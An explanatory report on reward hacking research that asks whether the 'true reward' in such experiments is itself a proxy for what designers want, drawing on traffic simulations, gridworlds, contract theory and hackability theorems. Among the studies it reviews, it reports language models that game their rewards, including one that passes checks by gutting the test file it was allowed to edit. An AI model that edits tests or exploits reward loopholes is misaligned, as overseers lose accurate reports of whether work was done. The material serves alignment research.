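# Is the "true reward" in reward hacking experiments just another proxy?

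## How experiments use a proxy reward and a true reward

Reward hacking is a failure in which an AI system that learns by maximising a score finds a way to raise it without doing what its designers intended. In one well-known case, a system steering a boat in a racing video game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists this case next to a human example, in which universities reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

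Researchers need two scores to study reward hacking in experiments. They train the system on one, the proxy reward, and judge the result by the other, the true reward. But someone also has to write the true reward or fit it to data, so it can have loopholes and gaps of its own.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. For a self-driving car, the state might be the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the action might be a change of speed. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, written $\pi$, which in most current work is a neural network. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers.

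The quantity that training pushes up is the expected return:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big]$$

The symbols $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the state and action at the first step, $s_1$ and $a_1$ are those at the next, and so on without end. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs of the policy, since both the policy and the environment may involve chance. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 at every step, the return is 10. Some papers, including *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$, which puts the return on the scale of a single step's reward without changing which policy has the highest return.

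The experimental design depends on the subscript $R$ in $J_R$, because the same policy has a different return under each reward function. Changing the reward function can also reverse which of two policies has the higher return. Write P for the proxy reward and T for the true reward. An agent trained on P is hacking its reward when it increases $J_P$ in a way that lowers $J_T$. Skalse and colleagues first formally defined reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues have since proposed a different definition.

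### The highway merging experiment

Much later work uses the environments and procedure from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The paper's best-known example takes place on a simulated highway.

Pan and colleagues first chose the environment and wrote T. Most cars in the simulator follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls a car on an on-ramp that has to merge onto the highway. It receives the position and speed of its own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets its car's acceleration. T rewards a shorter mean commute time and penalizes acceleration.

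They then derived P by changing T in one respect. The change can be a misweighting, where P has the same components as T but weights them differently. It can be ontological, where P measures the same concept by a different quantity. Or it can be a change of scope, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The change in the merging experiment is ontological, because P uses the mean velocity of all cars instead of mean commute time.

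The substitution looks harmless. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator and found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes when the controlled cars followed a common model of human driving. They call such an ordinary starting policy the base policy, and argue that designers pick their proxies with that sort of behaviour in mind.

Pan and colleagues then trained policies on P alone, using neural networks of many sizes. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Finally, they ran each trained policy and computed T.

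When a small neural network controls the car, it merges, and the cars on the highway slow down a little to let it in. When a larger one controls it, the car stops on the ramp and stays there. Mean velocity goes up because the many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but mean commute time gets worse because the people in the stopped car are stuck.

A made-up example shows how the mean velocity can rise while the mean commute gets worse. Suppose twenty cars, one of them on the ramp, each have to travel two kilometres. If the ramp car merges, everyone averages 20 metres per second and arrives after 100 seconds. If it stays parked, the other nineteen average 25 metres per second and arrive after 80 seconds. The mean velocity across all twenty cars rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. The mean commute also improves at first, but it exceeds 100 seconds once the parked car's trip has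 lasted more than eight minutes.

Pan and colleagues call the jump from merging to parking a phase transition, meaning that behaviour changes suddenly and T falls sharply as the system becomes more capable. The change is hard to predict from the behaviour of the smaller networks.

The experiments used this procedure with nine proxies in four environments: traffic, a simulated response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. The true reward T fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five it fell in a phase transition. A faulty reward function therefore does not always lead to hacking. However, this count is based mainly on varying network size. One Riverraid proxy, which put too little weight on smooth movement, was among the four harmless ones by that measure, but it lowered T once the agent trained for long enough.

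T can also fall when the proxy is a reasonable one. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between P and T over 30 runs of a policy and found it clearly positive in most cases, including cases of hacking. The one exception was the merging task with velocity in place of commute time, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues report a positive correlation, but the two results are compatible because the correlation depends on which policy produces the traffic. A designer who had checked speed against commute time on ordinary driving would have found nothing wrong.

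### The hidden performance function

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, uses an earlier form of the design. It presents a set of environments for testing safety, each a board of at most ten by ten cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In several of them, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal, and by default it loses one point per step. Besides the reward function that the agent receives, every environment has a second, hidden reward function that represents what the designers want. This is called the "performance function" and written $R^*$. Leike and colleagues call an environment a robustness problem if the two functions are identical. They call it a specification problem if the functions differ, because the mismatch imitates a designer who has left something out.

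In one of the specification problems, a box is in the way of the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and the agent can't move it back. The reward function doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but the performance function subtracts 10 points if it ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, ran language models on a version of this board. In that version, the short route earns 45 points of visible reward and 35 on the performance function, while a detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises visible reward therefore takes the short route, even though it scores lower on the performance function.

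In the box environment, the designers made T by adding a penalty to P, whereas Pan and colleagues started from T and altered it to make P. In both cases, the same people wrote both functions and chose where they differ.

Leike and colleagues write that in real cases the desired behaviour defines $R^*$ only implicitly, and the function is "inaccessible to the agent and the human designer". They add that each of their performance functions fits one particular environment and might not carry over to other instances of the same problem. For the environment with an off-switch, they note in a footnote that the function only approximates the property they wanted. The $R^*$ in these experiments is therefore a stand-in for the desired behaviour, which nobody has written down as a function in real cases.

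### Intended objective, true reward, proxy reward

The intended objective, U, is what the designer or the affected people care about, whether or not anyone has written it down. The true reward, T, is the function that the experimenter fixes and uses to judge the trained policy. The proxy reward, P, is the function used to train the policy. In the highway example, P is mean velocity and T is mean commute time. U is whatever people want from a road, which includes getting home soon and surely also unhurt.

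Papers often use the same term for both T and U. Laidlaw and colleagues introduce the true reward as the one "underlying the system designer's intent", but for the highway they define it as the negative of total commute time. Gallego describes the hidden function of the gridworlds as "the designer's true safety objective", although it consists of a few penalties in a program. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes U, which nobody can compute, when it defines the true objective as an unobserved quantity that captures "what developers actually want".

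Outside experiments, the middle layer is usually missing. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same terms to people using a finished language model. It treats the user's unspoken intent as the true reward and the typed prompt as the proxy, with nothing in between. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) likewise notes that no "ground-truth" reward function would exist in real-world use.

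Their own experiments happen to show that "true" describes a reward function's role in an experiment, not a kind of function. They used three of the simulators from Pan and colleagues and gave each two alternative ground-truth rewards. For traffic, one is the mean velocity of all vehicles, the same function that leads to the parked car when it is used as the proxy P.

The worry about these experiments can now be put exactly. An experiment measures the gap between P and T, while its readers want to know about the gap between P and U. If U had a return on the same scale as the other two, one could write:

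$$J_P(\pi)-J_U(\pi)=\big[J_P(\pi)-J_T(\pi)\big]+\big[J_T(\pi)-J_U(\pi)\big]$$

The experiment measures only the first bracket, which Gallego calls the "safety gap". The problem remains even without a common scale, because a fall in T from one policy to another is evidence of harm only if U ranks the two policies in the same order. Hardly anyone would dispute the ranking for a car that never leaves the ramp, but other cases are less clear.

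T can diverge from U through an exploit or an omission. An exploit is behaviour that scores high on a reward by using a loophole in it. Suppose the code for mean commute time counted only cars that complete their trip. A car parked forever would drop out of the average, and the parking policy would score well on T. An omission is something that is part of U but missing from T. In the twenty-car example, suppose the ramp car waits until the others have passed and finishes its trip in seven minutes. The mean commute is then 97 seconds, better than the 100 seconds with normal merging. The code contains no error, but T has no term for fairness to the driver who waits.

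The protocol gives some protection against exploits of T because the agent trains on P and so never searches for loopholes in T, although it may accidentally find loopholes that the two functions share. The protocol gives no protection against omissions in T.

### The design in 2026

Researchers still design experiments this way, often with the same simulators. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trained policies for the traffic simulator on a P made up of velocity, acceleration and headway (the distance to the car in front), and scored them on a T that replaces velocity with commute time. Both functions use the weights 1, 1 and 0.1, so they differ in only one term. In the paper's language-model environment, the rewards come from learned models instead of formulas, with a 70-million-parameter model for P and an 8-billion-parameter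 model for T. A learned model used as the true reward is called a gold reward model.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies before any training. One conceals whatever dirt it stands on, and the other carries dirt to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, the concealing policy averaged 24.0 on the proxy reward P and 0.0 on the true reward T, while the carrying policy averaged 23.9 on P and 3.6 on T.

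With language models, it is hard to find a task that has a loophole and a T that a program can compute exactly and with little compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. P is 1 if the test passes. T is 1 if the expression equals the target and obeys the rules, and T is not used in training. An attempt with P = 1 and T = 0 counts as a hack.

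One 7-billion-parameter model first learned from worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then went through reinforcement learning on P. By the end, it hacked in 96.3% of its attempts, almost always by gutting the test. Khalifa and colleagues chose a puzzle because true task rewards are often expensive or impossible to compute. Their T is about as hard to dispute as a written reward can be, but few people care about the task for its own sake.

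In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a text version of a gridworld where a boat should complete laps. The models instead moved back and forth over a single rewarded tile. They earned about 22 points of visible reward but scored close to 0 on the hidden function, which gives about 50 for completed laps.

Another result points the opposite way. In the off-switch environment, a model with no training on the task scored 41 points on the hidden function, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to pick up. The hidden function scores only the path, so a model that misunderstood the tile got the same score as one willing to accept shutdown would have.

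Some recent experimenters choose their words more carefully. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy against one automatic grader, then scores it with a panel of other graders, which it describes as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) keep the term "true reward" and define it as the hypothetical function "we would be happy to optimize". That definition describes something close to U, but the figures they report are values of T, obtained from answer keys and the verdicts of other language models.

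## The argument that every written reward is a proxy, and the main replies

T has no separate term in the usual vocabulary for specification failures. Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind set out this vocabulary in 2018, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) restates it in terms of objectives. The ideal objective is the hypothetical one that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective is the one they use to build the system. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

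Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, it does so within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping its distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does after deployment.

The ideal objective corresponds to U and the design objective to P. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) attributes misspecification to the gap between them. *Goal Misgeneralization* contrasts this with cases where the training feedback was correct but the system learned a different goal that also fit it. An experiment with a true reward can help tell the two failures apart. If a policy's return on P rises while its return on T falls, the policy learned what P rewards, and the fault lies in P, provided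 T is right.

But the experimenter also wrote the "true reward", T. T is a design specification for a measurement, and it can fall short of the ideal just as the proxy, P, can. *Alignment of Language Agents* also counts the environment as part of the specification. By that standard, the simulator is part of the measurement too, and even a flawless T would give misleading results in a simulator that models drivers badly.

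### The regress argument

These observations lead to a general argument against taking the word "true" at face value:

1. A written reward is a finite specification. It is a formula, a program or a trained network that scores behaviour on a limited set of features.
2. Nobody has written the intended objective U down in full.
3. T is a written reward, so T stands to U as P stands to T. It is a simplified version that can have loopholes and gaps.
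4. Adding detail to T produces another written reward, and the same argument applies to that one. The gap moves but doesn't close.

If the argument is sound, every written reward is a proxy, and checking any standard requires a truer one. This regress is vicious if an experiment establishes nothing until someone finds the final standard, and harmless otherwise.

Wang and colleagues give the first premise a mathematical form. They write an evaluator as $e(x,y)=C(z;x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's output, and $z$ is the rich set of features people care about. $C$ is a compression that gives many different outputs the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score equally. They apply this to both learned reward models and programs that check answers, so it covers any T that a computer can evaluate.

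A finite rule can still score infinitely many cases correctly. For example, a short program can check whether any arithmetic expression equals a given number. Compression is also harmless if it only merges behaviours that people regard as equally good. A commute timer gives the same score to a red car and a blue one, but the car's colour doesn't affect how good the commute is.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that nobody has written U down in full. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in effect show what happens when that premise doesn't hold. They imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to get a learning agent, Bob, to do a task she has in mind. In one version of the problem, Alice's task is a list of acceptable policies. An environment with four states and three actions has only 81 policies that pick a fixed action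 in each state, so she could go through them all. Given such a list, an efficient algorithm either finds a reward function that makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal or reports that none exists.

Abel and colleagues tried this on a textbook gridworld with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The usual reward is +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. Alice's list contained two policies that are extremely cautious near the fire. The agent quickly learned one of them when trained on the reward that the algorithm had built from the list. When trained on the usual reward, it ended up with a slightly different policy on average. The usual reward was a proxy for Alice's task, but the constructed reward was not, because the algorithm had a complete list to build it from.

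Nobody has such a list for a highway or an epidemic. The fourth premise also needs a reason why nobody could complete one, because if U is merely unwritten, someone could eventually close the gap by adding detail. The strongest candidates for that reason come from the economics of contracts.

P and T differ more than the third premise implies. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward can have two roles in training: it defines the task, and it supplies the "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn. T is used only to evaluate policies, never to train them, so it can be slow to compute and give an untrained agent no useful signal. An experimenter can therefore often bring T closer to U than a designer could bring P.

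Calling T a proxy also leaves open how much it differs from U. A proxy may still rank every policy anyone would consider in the same order as U. Skalse and colleagues use a theorem on hackability to address the mathematical question of how close T must be to U before optimising T can no longer lower U.

### Truth by stipulation

One reply is that T is the true reward because the experimenter defined it that way. Some AI safety researchers build "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for systems they deliberately make to show a particular failure so that they can study it. In such an experiment, T only has to be a second function that differs from P and is fixed in advance.

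The "true reward" can be read as stipulated, meaning whatever function the experiment uses as its standard, or as representative, standing for what people want in the situation that the simulator imitates. Pan and colleagues' paper supports both readings. Their protocol requires only a pair of functions, and they used two different true rewards for the game Riverraid, one that rewards staying alive and flying smoothly, and one that is the game score. But their introduction describes a recommender system where the true reward is users' well-being, which the engineers want to improve but find hard to measure, so they use clicks or watch time instead.

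The stipulation protects any claim that keeps its meaning when "second function" replaces "true reward", because such a claim does not depend on what anyone wants from the task. One example is the claim that a capable policy can raise P while lowering T. Others are the findings of Pan and colleagues that T can fall suddenly as the network grows and that P and T correlate less closely late in training than early on.

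The claims "this policy is harmful" and "this training method makes cars safer" both fail the test. If the experimenter defines mean velocity as the ground truth, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, the car that parks on the ramp counts as a success, even though its passengers are still stuck. Even the name of the phenomenon depends on U. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification "without achieving the intended outcome". If the true reward is merely stipulated, an experiment shows that two functions diverge, which is only part of that definition.

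Many of the claims that readers care about lie in between. Pan and colleagues conclude that designers will likely need to specify rewards more carefully as models grow. This forecast about real designers holds only if the pairs of P and T in the experiments resemble the pairs of P and U outside them, which they may not. If T instead counted the cars whose speed is a prime number, training a policy on P might well lower T, but designers would learn nothing from that. The proxies in the traffic experiments are more informative because people do confuse speed with short journeys and do monitor only the main roads. Recognising this requires only a rough idea of how designers go wrong, not a complete account of U.

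The regress therefore does not undermine claims that pass the test, because they do not depend on a further standard. The stipulation does not resolve the regress for claims about harm.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) accepts that a written reward is imperfect and changes how the robot uses it. It treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot should infer which objectives would have led a reasonably competent designer to write that reward for the environment the designer had in mind.

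Their model answers with a likelihood, the probability of the written reward given the intended one:

$$\Pr(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $\xi$ is one run through the environment, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as how many cells of grass the robot crossed. A reward is a set of weights on these features. The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ but intended $w^*$. $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\pi$ is how the designer expects the robot to behave there when given $\tilde w$. Under the formula, the designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is better by the intended standard. $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. At $\beta=0$ every written reward is equally likely, and at a high $\beta$ the designer almost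 always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then converts this likelihood into a probability for each possible $w^*$ given $\tilde w$.

A small invented example shows what the robot can learn in this way. The training map has a dirt route and a grass route to a target, and the designer can write one of two rewards, which send the robot along one route or the other. There are three candidate objectives:

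| Candidate objective | Dirt route | Grass route | Crossing lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava-blind | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lava-averse | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| Grass-loving | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With $\beta=1$, a designer with the lava-blind or the lava-averse objective writes the dirt reward with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 88%, while a grass-loving designer does so only 12% of the time. If the robot starts out regarding the three objectives as equally likely, then after receiving the dirt reward it should assign about 47% each to the lava-blind and lava-averse objectives and 6% to the grass-loving one. The dirt reward makes the grass-loving objective unlikely but doesn't help the robot distinguish between the other two, because the training map contained no lava.

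Now the robot moves to a map with a shortcut across lava. The shortcut is worth 3 if lava is harmless and −7 if it isn't. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes that reward literally crosses it. A robot that plans for the worse of the two leading candidate rewards stays on the dirt and gets 2 under either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a larger version of this on gridworld maps with 5% lava and counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. Robots that inferred the objective and planned cautiously entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot received only a string of 50 numbers for each cell and had no feature for lava. The task became much harder for every method, however, when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier.

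To score its test runs, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) had to stipulate a true objective that includes avoiding lava. Its evidence for a method of inferring unwritten objectives therefore depends on a written one. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers asked to see the method on a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person. Another asked what to do about the prior, meaning the probabilities the robot assigns to the possible objectives before it reads the reward.

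The regress returns in the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They also note that their model of the designer's mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic bias. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to worry about such bias, because it lists users' incorrect beliefs about the agent among the causes of misspecified rewards. In the formula, such a belief would be an error in $\pi$, as when a traffic engineer wrongly assumes that every controlled car will merge.

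Still, the regress is less harmful here than with an ordinary reward, because a gap in the written evidence leaves the robot uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Rudner and Toner report that this uncertainty makes systems more cautious and more inclined to seek correction. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

Experimenters could read T in the same way, as evidence about U that is strongest for the behaviour they had in mind when they wrote it. Mean commute time, for example, is good evidence about traffic in which everyone eventually arrives. But a policy that hacks P tends to do something nobody had in mind, so T may be least reliable where the experiment depends on it most. Anyone can look at a parked car and see that the score is right, but when the behaviour is harder to judge, the experimenter has to check T without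 a better measure to compare it with.

According to this reply, the regress is harmless as long as the candidate objectives include something close to U. If they all leave out a feature that matters, more evidence can't correct the omission, because an objective that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

### Specifications that outside norms complete

Economists and lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem in contracts. A complete contingent contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such a contract to a perfect reward function and observe that people are routinely unable to write complete contracts. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't state that the parties don't intend delivery if a hurricane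 destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's explanation of why contracts stay incomplete supplies the reasons that the regress argument needed. People can't think of every contingency, and working out the ones they can think of takes effort. Some things that matter are impossible to describe unambiguously or to verify. The equivalent for rewards is something that no known technique can get a machine to learn. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Parties to a contract may even do better to leave a matter open for renegotiation or for a court if they expect to know more later.

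Adding detail can also make a contract worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who considered paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The scores are easy to measure, but rewarding them draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. The fourth premise of the regress argument therefore, if anything, understates the problem for P, since an extra term can widen the gap between P and U. T avoids this problem because no policy trains on it.

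Contracts nevertheless work, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot rewarded for every box it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path, while a human mover on the same terms walks around it. The written contract is only part of the mover's agreement, and implied terms from law and custom fill in the rest. The mover expects that breaking the vase would mean paying for it, losing future work, or simply feeling ashamed.

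An engineer can't fix the robot by adding those norms to the reward function, because they depend too much on circumstances. Few people will care about a vase if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, but the patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all this down is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out how a community would judge an action, as the mover does.

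The reply applies to T as well as to robots. When people dispute a contract, a judge or a community eventually decides what it requires. The decision holds without a complete text behind it, so there is no need for an endless series of longer contracts. Similarly, when people watch the highway simulation and agree that a car parked on the ramp is a failure, they apply an understanding of what roads are for that mean commute time only partly captures. If T had scored the parked car well, they would have concluded that T was wrong.

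That only works if someone exercises the judgement. For a benchmark on detecting bad policies, a researcher who worked on the merging experiment labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous based on how its score on T compared with those of other policies. Because these labels depend on T, they can't reveal anything T omits.

Outside norms make the regress harmless when the experimenters look at the behaviour itself and the people concerned would broadly agree about it. The regress becomes a problem again when a program replaces the judge, because the program is another finite specification. Norms also don't help with behaviour so new that no community has a settled view of it.

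### Whether there is a single intended objective

The regress argument assumes that there is a U that T can fail to match. That is doubtful if the people affected want different things. Suppose a town votes on whether to widen its highway, add a bus lane or close a ramp. Anna ranks the plans in that order. Ben prefers the bus lane, then the closure, then the widening. Carla prefers the closure, then the widening, then the bus lane. By two votes to one, the town prefers the widening to the bus lane, the bus lane to the closure, and the closure to the widening. No reward function can assign the three plans numbers that match these votes.

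Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield rely on a more general result in welfare economics. Arrow and Sen showed that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own utility. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and the outcome will conflict with some people's values, a misalignment that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe as inevitable.

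A single person's values may not fit a reward function either. The reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) represent a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

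Four of these are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness requires the goal to rank any two options, even if it ranks them as equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one in the town vote. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses their order. Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is as good as the second. Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time. Placing the same step before two possible futures must scale the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

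Breaking the axiom about time is the least serious failure. A goal that satisfies the four classic axioms still has a reward function, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before. Most work in reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Abel and colleagues show that Markov rewards can't express some ordinary tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

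Another of their cases can be illustrated with housework. A robot alternates between two rooms and can either sweep or dust in each. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and dust the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which job. A Markov reward assigns a fixed number to each of the four combinations of room and job. The two acceptable policies together use each number once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, in which the robot does the same job in both rooms, so the two pairs have the same total return. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones must have it too.

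Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching Markov reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

But none of this casts doubt on U. The owner of the cleaning robot knows exactly what she wants, and a reward that depends on what the robot did in the previous room can express it. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about some attitudes to risk. If someone dislikes variable totals strongly enough, their best choice now depends on whether their luck was good or bad earlier, so the reward must also depend on what happened earlier.

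Memory doesn't help with a limit on expected harm. Suppose a city wants the shortest commutes that keep average emissions at or below 100 units. A steady plan gives 20-minute commutes and 90 units of emissions, and a fast plan gives 15 minutes and 110 units. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the city prefers the steady one. A clean plan gives 30 minutes and 60 units. Now suppose the city must toss a coin between the clean plan and one of the other two. Pairing it with the steady plan gives averages of 25 minutes and 75 units, while pairing it with the fast plan gives 22.5 minutes and 85 units. Both pairings stay within the limit, so the city now prefers the fast plan. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate continuity as well. U is definite in this example, but no T that is a single reward function can match it everywhere.

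Incomparable values are a more direct threat to U. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that justice and mercy may be impossible to rank against each other, which is different from being equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had argued that a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to them by arguing against relying on scalar rewards. The five axioms show what a defender of the hypothesis has to believe, but not whether human values are in fact complete.

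If people's values are incomplete or in conflict, U is best treated as a partial ranking, which puts some policies above others and leaves the remaining pairs open. T can still be wrong about the pairs that U ranks, and the regress argument stands for those. For example, U ranks merging above parking on the ramp, so a T that ranks parking higher is wrong even if people disagree about traffic policy in general. The regress stops at the open pairs, because there is no truer ranking of them to find. For the same reason, an experimenter who wants to call one of those policies harmful can't settle the matter by specifying T more carefully, but can state whose ranking T follows. Pan and colleagues do this for blood glucose control. They define the true reward "from this patient's perspective", where the patient may choose the cheapest treatment over the least risky one.

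## How close a written reward must come to the intended objective

The regress argument does not show how large a difference between T and U an experiment can tolerate. Several papers study how close a proxy P must come to the true reward T before it is safe to optimise. Their mathematics holds for any two reward functions, so T can take the proxy's place and U the true reward's. This report makes that substitution; the papers state their results for P and T. Skalse and colleagues come close to making it when they treat the reward for a narrow task as a proxy for broad human values. The substitution also assumes that U is a reward function, which is the favourable case.

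### Ruling out every reversal

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For T and U, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi')>J_T(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_U(\pi')<J_U(\pi)$$

T and U are unhackable if no change of policy, among those under consideration, raises one return while lowering the other. The definition allows ties, so a change of policy can lower U while T stays the same. Even an unhackable T can therefore fail to reflect harm, though it never rises when U falls.

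Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each room at 1 point. A T that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A T that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. T can also get the weights somewhat wrong. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a T that gives each room 1 point is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same T is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Roughly, T can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

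This tolerance disappears once policies can be stochastic, choosing actions at random with set probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same return). A trivial T is useless as a standard, so T would have to rank all policies exactly as U does for the pair to be unhackable.

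The theorem holds because returns are linear in visit frequencies. Let $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose a car has only two routes and the policy takes the highway with probability $p$. The returns $J_T$ and $J_U$ are then both straight lines when plotted against $p$. If neither line is flat, they must slope either the same way or in opposite directions. If they slope the same way, T and U give the same ranking of all policies. If they slope in opposite directions, every change in $p$ raises one return and lowers the other.

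With three outcomes, T and U can agree about which outcomes are better and still conflict over how much better they are. The numbers here are invented:

| Trip | T | U |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 |
| Slow | 4 | 6 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of quick or stuck | 5 | 5 |

T and U rank the three certain outcomes in the same order, but a policy that switches from the slow trip to the gamble raises T and lowers U. With the other values fixed, some odds for the gamble will produce such a disagreement unless the slow trip gets exactly 6 points.

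The theorem's policies use the same action probabilities every time they reach a given state, which complicates the proof because they can't toss a coin once and stick with the result. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once walks to one end, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues show that small adjustments to the action probabilities can shift the visit frequencies in every direction the environment allows, so the linear argument still works. The theorem also holds among policies that are close to optimal and among those that are nearly deterministic, so excluding bad policies doesn't avoid the result.

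*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem another way and extends it to simulators, which even a flawless T depends on. Again leaving aside trivial cases, a simulator puts some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does.

The same paper gives a formula for how large these reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most one percentage point. If one policy earns more in the simulator and another earns more in reality, the two gaps in return can't both exceed about 0.8 at $\gamma=0.9$, where returns go up to 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, where returns go up to 100, that limit rises to about 50, because the errors build up over a longer horizon.

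### Comparing a handful of policies

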